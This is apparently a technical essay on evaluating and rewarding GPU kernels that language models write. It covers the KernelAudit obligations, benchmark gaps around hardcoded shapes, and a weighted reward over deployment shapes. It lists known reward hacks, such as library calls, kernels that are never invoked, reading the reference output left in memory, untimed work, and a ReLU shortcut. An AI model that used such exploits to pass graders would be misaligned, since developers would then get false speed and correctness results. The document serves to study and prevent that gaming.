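*KernelAudit* describes three obligations that an acceptable kernel must meet. The *semantic* obligation is to match the reference on valid inputs. The *implementation* obligation is to do the work in the way the task requires, for example without calling an existing library to do it. The *measurement* obligation is that the reported time covers all the work that produces the output. The task's contract defines which inputs are valid and which libraries a kernel may use.

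To test the implementation obligation, the audit records which library functions the kernel calls, replaces their results with random noise, and checks whether the final output changes. If it does, the output depends on the library. The contract determines whether that dependence is a violation.

Li and colleagues applied the audit to 716 kernels and compared its verdicts with those of six existing graders, some of which they had to reconstruct from publications. The audit passed 172 kernels, failed 397 and left 147 undecided. Excluding the undecided kernels, 52% to 67% of those that a grader accepted failed the audit. The graders rejected 5% to 12% of the kernels that the audit passed.

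The audit does not show that most accepted kernels are hacks. It found implementation violations in 313 kernels and wrong outputs in 118, with some overlap. For the two main collections, the researchers had added the rule that a kernel must do its core work without a library, and the original prompts did not generally ban libraries. The audit failed one handwritten kernel that spent 99.6% of its GPU time in NVIDIA's library, but both human reviewers called it clean. The audit caught about 96% of the kernels that reviewers judged defective but passed only 63% of those they judged clean. It found no timing violations, though it missed one of the three that the researchers had planted.

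Under this scheme, signs of specialization, such as a fixed shape that the contract permits, count against a kernel only if it also gives a wrong output on a valid input. No kernel in the two main collections failed on these grounds. This isn't good evidence that none should have, because the tests lost their shape changes so easily.

Half of the audit's runs took about a minute or less, but 5% took more than 18 minutes. The audit is also conservative. When Li and colleagues used it to choose a kernel for each of 232 tasks, it approved one for only 62 (27%). Reviewers judged one of those 62 kernels unsafe and had not reviewed another. The six graders approved kernels for 40 to 91% of the tasks, but 15 to 41% of the kernels they chose were unsafe. Anyone using the audit in training would also have to choose a reward for kernels it leaves undecided, and a reward of zero would penalize some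 good ones.

### What benchmarks do about shape

Version 0.1 of KernelBench still gives each problem only one shape, although it changed the problem sizes. In the shortest of the original problems, kernel launch time could hide the difference between good and bad code. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab therefore enlarged the short problems and shrank the slowest ones, aiming for 1 to 15 milliseconds each. Scores now depend mainly on how well a kernel uses the GPU's arithmetic and memory.

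However, the change makes the benchmark less informative about small inputs. A language model processing six tokens runs many kernels that last only microseconds, and a kernel tuned for a large matrix may be a poor choice for inputs that small.

The same release recommends comparing a kernel's running time with the shortest time the hardware allows. Multiplying two 4096 by 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers takes about 137 billion operations. An H100 can do at most about 990 trillion per second, so any time below 0.138 milliseconds is suspicious. This check needs no new inputs, and it would catch the ReLU shortcut, which finished far sooner than the GPU could have read the tensor. It would not catch a kernel with a hardcoded dimension, which does all its work at a plausible speed.

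A seemingly impossible speedup can also come from a legitimate kernel. Zhang and colleagues found three KernelBench problems whose output is zero for every input because the steps cancel out. GPT-5.5 wrote kernels that return zeros directly, with speedups of 34x to 235x. Because these kernels are correct for all inputs, the researchers removed the problems rather than treating the kernels as hacks.

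Other benchmarks, including robust-kbench, do vary shapes or value distributions, according to Zhang and colleagues. In the *KernelAudit* comparison of six graders, the robust-kbench grader rejected the most kernels that the audit had passed (21 of 172), and a likely reason is that it had the tightest tolerance. *FastKernels* tests with recorded shapes, and *FlashInfer-Bench* labels sizes as constant or variable, so a model can see which ones it may safely fix.

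### Do published lists of hacks include hardcoded dimensions?

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists four common hacks: calling a library instead of writing a kernel, writing a kernel but never calling it, doing nothing so that the grader reads the reference's output left in memory, and finishing work outside the timed period. The list does not include hardcoding dimensions.

Teams that train models on kernel speed describe similar problems, such as copying the reference (Baronio and colleagues; *Dr. Kernel*). Tehrani and colleagues use a program to check whether the submitted code can run and a language model to look for hacks. They also had a language model propose realistic tensor sizes for each training problem, which makes the timings more meaningful but doesn't by itself test a kernel at more than one size.

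The Stanford list's omission of hardcoding fits the benchmark's stated aim of producing specialized kernels. But the list only gives examples seen so far, so the omission doesn't show that the lab considered hardcoding and approved it. It also doesn't show that hardcoding is rare. Developers usually notice a hack because the speedup is absurd or the kernel is missing, but a hardcoded kernel shows neither sign, and a grader that tests only one shape can't detect the hardcoding.

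Zhang and colleagues accept the copied loop lengths. They warn against hardcoding, by which they mainly mean shortcuts for particular values.

### Which check catches which kernel?

The table assumes that the grader checks outputs before it times anything, and that the missing mask affects only sizes that don't divide evenly.

| Check | Guarded, with correct fallback | Strict | Unchecked | Missing mask | ReLU shortcut | Cumulative product that stops at zero |
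|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New values, same shape | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails on negative numbers | Passes |
| New shapes, outputs only | Passes | Stops with an error | Fails | Fails at odd sizes | Passes | Passes |
| Timing at held-out shapes | Drops to the fallback's speed | Has no time to report | Fails the output check | Fails at odd sizes | Loses its speedup | Stays fast on long rows |
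| Hidden dimensions | Model can't write the constant | Model can't write the constant | Model can't write the constant | Still possible | Model can't recognize the shape | Still possible |
| Recompiling for other sizes | Passes if sizes are parameters | Passes if sizes are parameters | Passes if sizes are parameters, but still lacks a guard | Fails at odd sizes | Passes | Passes |
| Reading the code | Shows the guard and fallback | Shows the limit | Shows that the guard is missing | Easy to overlook | Shows that the guard checks the wrong thing | Shows the early stop, but readers may disagree about it |

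## How should the generality a deployment needs decide the reward?

A strict kernel, which stops with an error on every input shape except one, suits a system that only uses that shape but would break a system that receives others. No check can determine the reward for such a kernel until someone has written down which shapes the deployment needs and how often each one occurs. A developer can then compute the reward from that information.

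### A reward in two parts

Let D be the required domain, the set of shapes and values on which the deployment needs correct output. For each shape s in D, let w(s) be the fraction of calls with that shape, so that the fractions add up to 1. Let T_ref(s) and T_k(s) be the running times of the reference and of kernel k at that shape. The reward R is

R(k) = 0, if k gives a wrong output, crashes or stops with an error on any input in D

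R(k) = [Σ w(s) · T_ref(s)] / [Σ w(s) · T_k(s)], otherwise

The numerator is the average time per call with the reference, and the denominator is the average time per call with the kernel. Averaging the times first, instead of averaging the speedups, gives long calls more weight, as it should. If 90% of calls take 0.1 ms with the reference and 10% take 10 ms, a kernel that runs the short calls twice as fast scores 1.04, and one that runs the long calls twice as fast scores 1.85. Averaging the speedups over all calls would give them 1.9 and 1.1, although the second kernel saves far more time.

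A reward of zero is reasonable even for a kernel that fails only on rare shapes, because tolerating its errors gains almost no speed. Suppose a kernel is twice as fast as the reference on 99.9% of calls and wrong on the rest. At a million calls a day, it returns a thousand wrong answers. Adding a guard that sends those calls to the reference removes all the errors and still leaves a speedup of 1.998.

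This rule combines ideas that existing work supports separately. It is standard to reward speed only when a kernel is correct. *MusaCoder* (2026), a training system for Moore Threads GPUs, gives speed bonuses only to kernels that pass every test and don't fall back on PyTorch to do the computation.

The closest precedent for giving a zero to the whole declared set when code fails on any shape in it comes from supercomputing, where one program may have to run on several kinds of machine. *A Metric for Performance Portability* (2016) scores a program by the harmonic mean of its efficiency over a chosen set of machines (the number of machines divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the efficiencies), and sets the score to zero if the program fails on any of them. *A Performance-Portable SYCL Implementation of CRK-HACC for Exascale* (2023), which applies the metric to a physics simulation, notes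 that the metric doesn't penalize separate code paths for particular machines. If shapes replace machines, the metric likewise doesn't penalize branches specialized for particular shapes.

The best example of weighting is Atrex-Bench, an Alibaba benchmark described in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It weights each operation by its share of GPU time in recordings from clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators. Five of the 30 operations carry about 64% of the weight. The weighting affected the results. GPT-5.5's kernels reached 12.9% of the hardware's maximum speed on the median operation, but their weighted score was 10.7%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 10.4% and 5.9%.

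However, Atrex-Bench weights operations, not the shapes within them. It scores an operation by the median over the shapes where the kernel was correct, so a kernel that is correct at only one shape keeps the full score from that shape. None of these works combines a score of zero for any failure in the domain with weights for the shapes of a single kernel, or trains a model on that combination.

### Four kernels and three mixes of shapes

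Suppose the reference takes 1.0 ms at every shape, and one particular shape is much more common than the others. Four kernels compete to replace it:

- A takes 0.5 ms at the common shape and gives wrong results elsewhere.
- B is A with a guard, and it falls back to the reference at other shapes.
- C is a general kernel that takes 0.8 ms at every shape.
- D uses A's code behind a guard and C's code at other shapes.

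If the common shape makes up 60% of calls, B takes 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.70 ms on average, a speedup of 1.43. D takes 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62 ms, a speedup of 1.61. The same calculation for other mixes gives:

| Calls at the common shape | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 60% | 0 | 1.43 | 1.25 | 1.61 |
| 30% | 0 | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.41 |

A earns a reward only in the top row, where the required domain contains only the common shape. Testing at that shape alone would give A, B and D a reward of 2.00 in every row.

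If the common shape makes up a fraction p of calls, B takes 1.0 − 0.5p ms on average, which is less than C's 0.8 ms only when p is above 0.4. D is never slower than either, because it matches B at the common shape and C at the others. But D requires writing and maintaining two kernels, which may not be worthwhile if the common shape is rare.

These numbers ignore the time the guard takes. A guard that adds a full microsecond raises D's time at the common shape from 0.5 to 0.501 ms, which hardly matters. But suppose all the kernel times were 100 times shorter, so that the reference took 10 microseconds, and the GPU had to wait for the guard on every call. D's kernel would save 3 microseconds over C at the common shape, but the guard would add 1 microsecond to every call, so D would be faster than C only if the common shape made up more than a third of calls. At 30%, D would average 8.1 microseconds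 and C 8.0. The share above which B is faster than C would rise from 40% to 60%.

### When does specialization repay its compilation time?

Suppose A's code takes 60 seconds to compile and saves 0.5 ms per call over the reference. It has to run 60 / 0.0005 = 120,000 times to save as much time as it took to compile. A model with 40 layers that calls the kernel once per layer reaches that count in 3,000 steps, so a busy server might recover the compile time within minutes.

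Only calls at the common shape count towards that total. If they make up 30% of the traffic, B needs 400,000 calls altogether. The saving also depends on the alternative. An engineer who already has C saves only 0.3 ms per call by adding A's code, so the break-even point rises to 200,000 calls at the common shape.

A developer who knows roughly how many calls the kernel will serve can add the compilation time to the bottom of the reward. With every call at the common shape, the speedup over N calls is

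(N × 1.0 ms) / (N × 0.5 ms + 60 s)

This equals 1.00 at 120,000 calls, 1.82 at 1.2 million and 1.98 at 12 million. For a long-running deployment, the compilation time therefore becomes negligible, unless each new copy of the server has to compile again.

Benchmarks usually leave build time out of the reward. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which had AI agents speed up 32 scientific programs for ordinary processors, reports it separately. That is reasonable for a program that someone builds once and runs for months. But a kernel compiled separately for each of a thousand rare shapes could earn an excellent reward this way and still make a service slower.

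### Which average should the reward use?

The ratio of average times is one of several ways to combine results from different shapes. Another is the geometric mean of the speedups, with equal weight for each shape, and a cautious developer might use only the lowest speedup. The table compares them for ten shapes, with the common one making up 60% of calls:

| Kernel | Ratio of average times | Geometric mean over ten shapes | Lowest speedup |
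|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.43 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| C | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| D | 1.61 | 1.31 | 1.25 |

B saves more time than C in this deployment, but C scores higher on the other two measures. The geometric mean also depends on how many shapes the developer lists. With three shapes, B scores 1.26, slightly higher than C, but adding a fourth lowers B's score to 1.19 and puts it below C, even if the users' calls haven't changed.

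Nematallah (2026) argues in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* that the choice of mean should depend on what the user wants to improve. If the aim is to reduce total running time, the right summary is the harmonic mean of the speedups, weighted by each part's share of the original time, which equals the ratio of average times. The geometric mean is appropriate when an equal percentage improvement matters equally everywhere. For example, in one SPEC benchmark suite, one program took 503 seconds on a certain machine and another took 113, but the longer running time doesn't make the first program 4.5 times as important.

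The ratio of average times suits a deployment better than the geometric mean of speedups, because the times of a deployment's calls add up to a total. It is also harder to inflate with one very large speedup. Suppose a kernel has a speedup of 374x, like the ReLU shortcut, at one of ten equally common shapes and matches the reference at the rest. The geometric mean of its speedups is 1.81. If the reference takes equally long at each shape, the ratio of average times is only 1.11, because the other nine shapes still take as long as before.

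Scoring by the lowest speedup encourages work on whatever shape is slowest. That suits a system with a strict deadline for every call, but it rewards D no more than C, so a model would have no reason to write the specialized code. It also lets one noisy measurement determine the whole reward.

A program with a high average speedup can still be slower on some inputs. Liu and colleagues give the example of speedups of 0.75 and 1000, which have an equally weighted harmonic mean of about 1.5. They found such slowdowns mainly among programs with small overall gains. Of 342 correct programs that were faster than the original overall, 102 were slower on at least one input, 28 of them by more than 5%. None of the 107 programs that were at least twice as fast overall was slower on any input.

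A developer who can't accept slowdowns can add a floor, for example that no shape may run more than 5% slower than the reference. Checking the floor requires repeated measurements. Among Liu and colleagues' programs with an overall speedup of at least 1.25, eight appeared slower on some input, but only one of the eight was slower in every repeated timing.

### Three deployments

For a camera system that always runs the same vision model on one image at a time, the domain contains a single shape for each operation and every pixel value the camera can produce. A earns its full 2.00 here, since the system never uses other shapes. The ReLU shortcut would still earn nothing if negative numbers can reach that operation, because fixing the shape doesn't fix the values. Engineers can tune heavily for such a system, since every call benefits. Comparing the model's dimensions with the kernel's once,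 when the program loads, would be a sensible precaution in case somebody later installs a different model.

A service that answers requests from many users has a mixed domain, where the hidden size is fixed at, for example, 4096 while the number of tokens per step varies from 1 to the server's limit. A kernel that fixes only the hidden size can be correct on this whole domain, and it then gets full reward for its speedup. If the kernel also fixes the number of tokens at 32 and has no fallback, it gets zero reward because it doesn't handle other token counts.

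The weights for such a service should come from its own records, such as the call counts that Oliaro and colleagues collect. Yang and colleagues keep model dimensions exact and group similar token counts together, which reduces thousands of slightly different shapes to a manageable list. They also measure a language model's two phases, reading the prompt and producing the answer, separately. The same operation may run in both phases, but on thousands of tokens at a time in the first and only a few in the second. A floor is useful here too, because a good average doesn't help a user with an unusually long prompt.

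A public library has to handle every shape it is documented to support, and its developers don't know how often callers will pass each one. An equally weighted geometric mean, like the one Ye and colleagues use, is defensible when there is no usage data.

If the developers have records from a few users, they can compute a separate reward for each one. Suppose one user needs only the common shape and another never needs it. B gives them speedups of 2.00 and 1.00, C gives both 1.25, and D gives them 2.00 and 1.25. The library should use D if its developers can maintain it. Without D, choosing between B and C means favouring one user, which a single average would hide.

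### What if the task never states its domain?

Most benchmark problems include an example input but don't specify which other inputs matter. Veit calls this kind of omission a *claim-scope gap*. Two kernels can both fit a task's description and still give different results, because the description leaves open what they must do. More testing can't close the gap. A test at 80 channels shows that GPT-5.5's 64-channel loop is wrong there, but not whether anyone needed 80 channels.

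The best remedy is to state in the task which input shapes and sizes the kernel must support. Xing and colleagues already mark each dimension as fixed or variable and can add constraints that relate one dimension to another. Adding a range for each variable dimension would supply most of what is still missing. The model should see these requirements before it writes the kernel, because a reward for meeting an unstated requirement mostly measures how well the model guesses.

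Sometimes nobody can supply a domain, as with an old collection of problems written with no deployment in mind. A sensible default is to time the kernel at the given shape and require that, at every other shape the reference accepts, it either returns the right answer or stops with a clear error.

Under this default, A earns nothing as written but would earn 2.00 with one added line that checks the shape. The same is true of the 64-channel loop and the 128-wide projection, where Zhang and colleagues disagreed with their AI judges. The check keeps the constant loop length and removes the silent error. Applying the default to kernels that models wrote before they were told about it would be unfair, so developers should apply it only to new submissions.

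When in doubt, it is safer to declare a domain that is too wide than one that is too narrow. Suppose a developer requires correct results at every shape, but all actual calls have the common shape. The unused shapes have a weight of zero, so B and D still earn 2.00, and the only downside is the effort of writing a fallback. If the developer instead declares only the common shape and other shapes later arrive, A will have earned the full reward but will return wrong results for those shapes.

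The fallback can take a lot of work for extreme shapes, such as rows too long for the GPU's shared memory. In those cases, a reasonable substitute is to document the limit and return an error when an input exceeds it.

### When a kernel rejects other shapes with an error

A kernel that raises an error on an input outside the required domain is behaving correctly, as in the contract Veit wrote for an attention kernel. If it raises an error on an input the deployment requires, a request fails, so the kernel earns zero.

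An exception applies if the surrounding software catches the error and runs the reference instead. Users then get B's behaviour, even though the kernel has no fallback. The developer should score the kernel and the reference together, which in the example gives 1.43 when 60% of calls have the common shape. The timing has to include the failed attempts.

This works only if the kernel checks the shape before it does anything else. If the kernel crashes the whole program, the fallback can't run, and if it fails partway through, it may already have overwritten its input. A grader that records both kinds of failure as "error" would therefore reward kernels whose failures a fallback can't recover from.

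### Domains too large to test

A service that accepts batches of 1 to 128 texts with 1 to 4096 tokens each has 524,288 possible shapes. Testing one kernel on all of them would take more than 14 hours at a tenth of a second per test. Other variables multiply the number of tests. Veit estimates that testing 100 kernels across a handful of software systems, versions, number formats and levels of load would require 90,000 combinations, even with only five classes of shape.

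The reward then has to rely on a sample, and a random sample of the service's recorded calls gives only a limited guarantee. If 300 randomly chosen calls all give correct results, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of calls fail. At a million calls a day, thousands could still be wrong. Rare shapes at the edges of a range hardly ever appear in such a sample. The grader should therefore add the small boundary sizes that Sarkar recommends, the largest permitted size, and sizes on both sides of every guard.

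A pass still means only that the tests found no fault, which is how Li and colleagues define it for *KernelAudit*. In training, the grader can run a small sample of tests on each kernel and save longer tests for the kernels that score well, since most of the others will never reach a user.

The structure of a kernel also affects how much testing it needs. B runs new code at only one shape and trusted reference code everywhere else, so a tester can concentrate on that shape, its values and the guard. C runs new code at all 524,288 shapes. When 30% of calls have the common shape, C's speedup of 1.25 is only slightly higher than B's 1.18. An engineer who can't test C thoroughly might reasonably deploy B instead.

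### When usage changes after deployment

A change in the mix of shapes leaves B, C and D correct but can reverse their ranking. If the common shape falls from 60% of calls to 30%, B's speedup drops from 1.43 to 1.18 and C becomes the better choice. *Vortex* (2024), which presents a rival compiler, reports a similar loss for the compiler DietCode, whose matrix-multiplication kernels lost performance when M was outside the range they were compiled for, 128 to 255.

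An operator can watch for this by counting how often each guard succeeds. In the example, C becomes a better choice than B when the common shape drops below 40% of calls. Yang and colleagues recompute their weights whenever they refresh their recordings, and a developer who trains models on such a reward could do the same.

If the future mix is uncertain, the developer can calculate the reward for several plausible mixes and use the lowest. Over the range from 30% to 60%, B's lowest reward is 1.18, C's is 1.25 and D's is 1.41. Using the lowest reward is less pessimistic than scoring by the slowest shape, because it includes only plausible mixes.

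A shape outside the required domain is a more serious change, because the reward never covered it. The operator should keep a guard against such shapes even if none has arrived. Without one, a model update or a higher token limit could cause a kernel that legitimately earned its reward to produce silent errors.

### Does a wide domain blunt the learning signal?

Ye and colleagues search at a single shape because they expect a score over many shapes to give a weaker signal. The four-kernel example shows how this could happen. If a model improves A's code from 0.5 to 0.4 ms, the speedup measured only at the common shape rises from 2.0 to 2.5, or 25%. When the common shape makes up 30% of calls, the same improvement in D raises the reward from 1.41 to 1.47, or about 4%.

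Timing noise could easily hide a 4% gain, and fast programs can be noisier than slow ones. In one example that Liu and colleagues measured, repeated timings on the same input typically varied by about 3.5% for the original program and 34% for the optimized version. This is a single program on ordinary processors, but it suggests that noise estimates from a slow reference can be too low for faster versions.

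The grader could instead check outputs across the required domain and time only the common shape, just as Zhang and colleagues alter the input values only for the correctness check. A would then earn zero, and the improvement to 0.4 ms would count as the full 25%.

With this separation, B and D would both receive 2.00, so the model would have no incentive to speed up the other shapes. That doesn't matter for the camera system. For a service with a varied mix, training could start with timing at one shape and switch to the weighted reward once the model reliably writes fast kernels. Alternatively, training could use the weighted reward throughout but show the model its kernel's time at each shape, so that it can still see which change helped.

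A strict correctness requirement can also weaken the training signal. If a model's kernels nearly always fail on some input in the domain, nearly all of them earn zero, and the reward doesn't distinguish near misses from worse failures. Grading the failures solves this. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) bases the penalty for wrong outputs on the share of tests a program passes, and adds a reward for speed only if the program passes all of them. It also uses the logarithm of the speedup and caps the speedup at 16x, which prevents one extreme result from dominating training.

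Graded penalties make the choice of test shapes more important. If nine out of ten tests use the common shape, A passes 90% of them and is penalized only slightly. If the tests cover the domain evenly, A fails most of them, and adding the guard raises the reward a lot.
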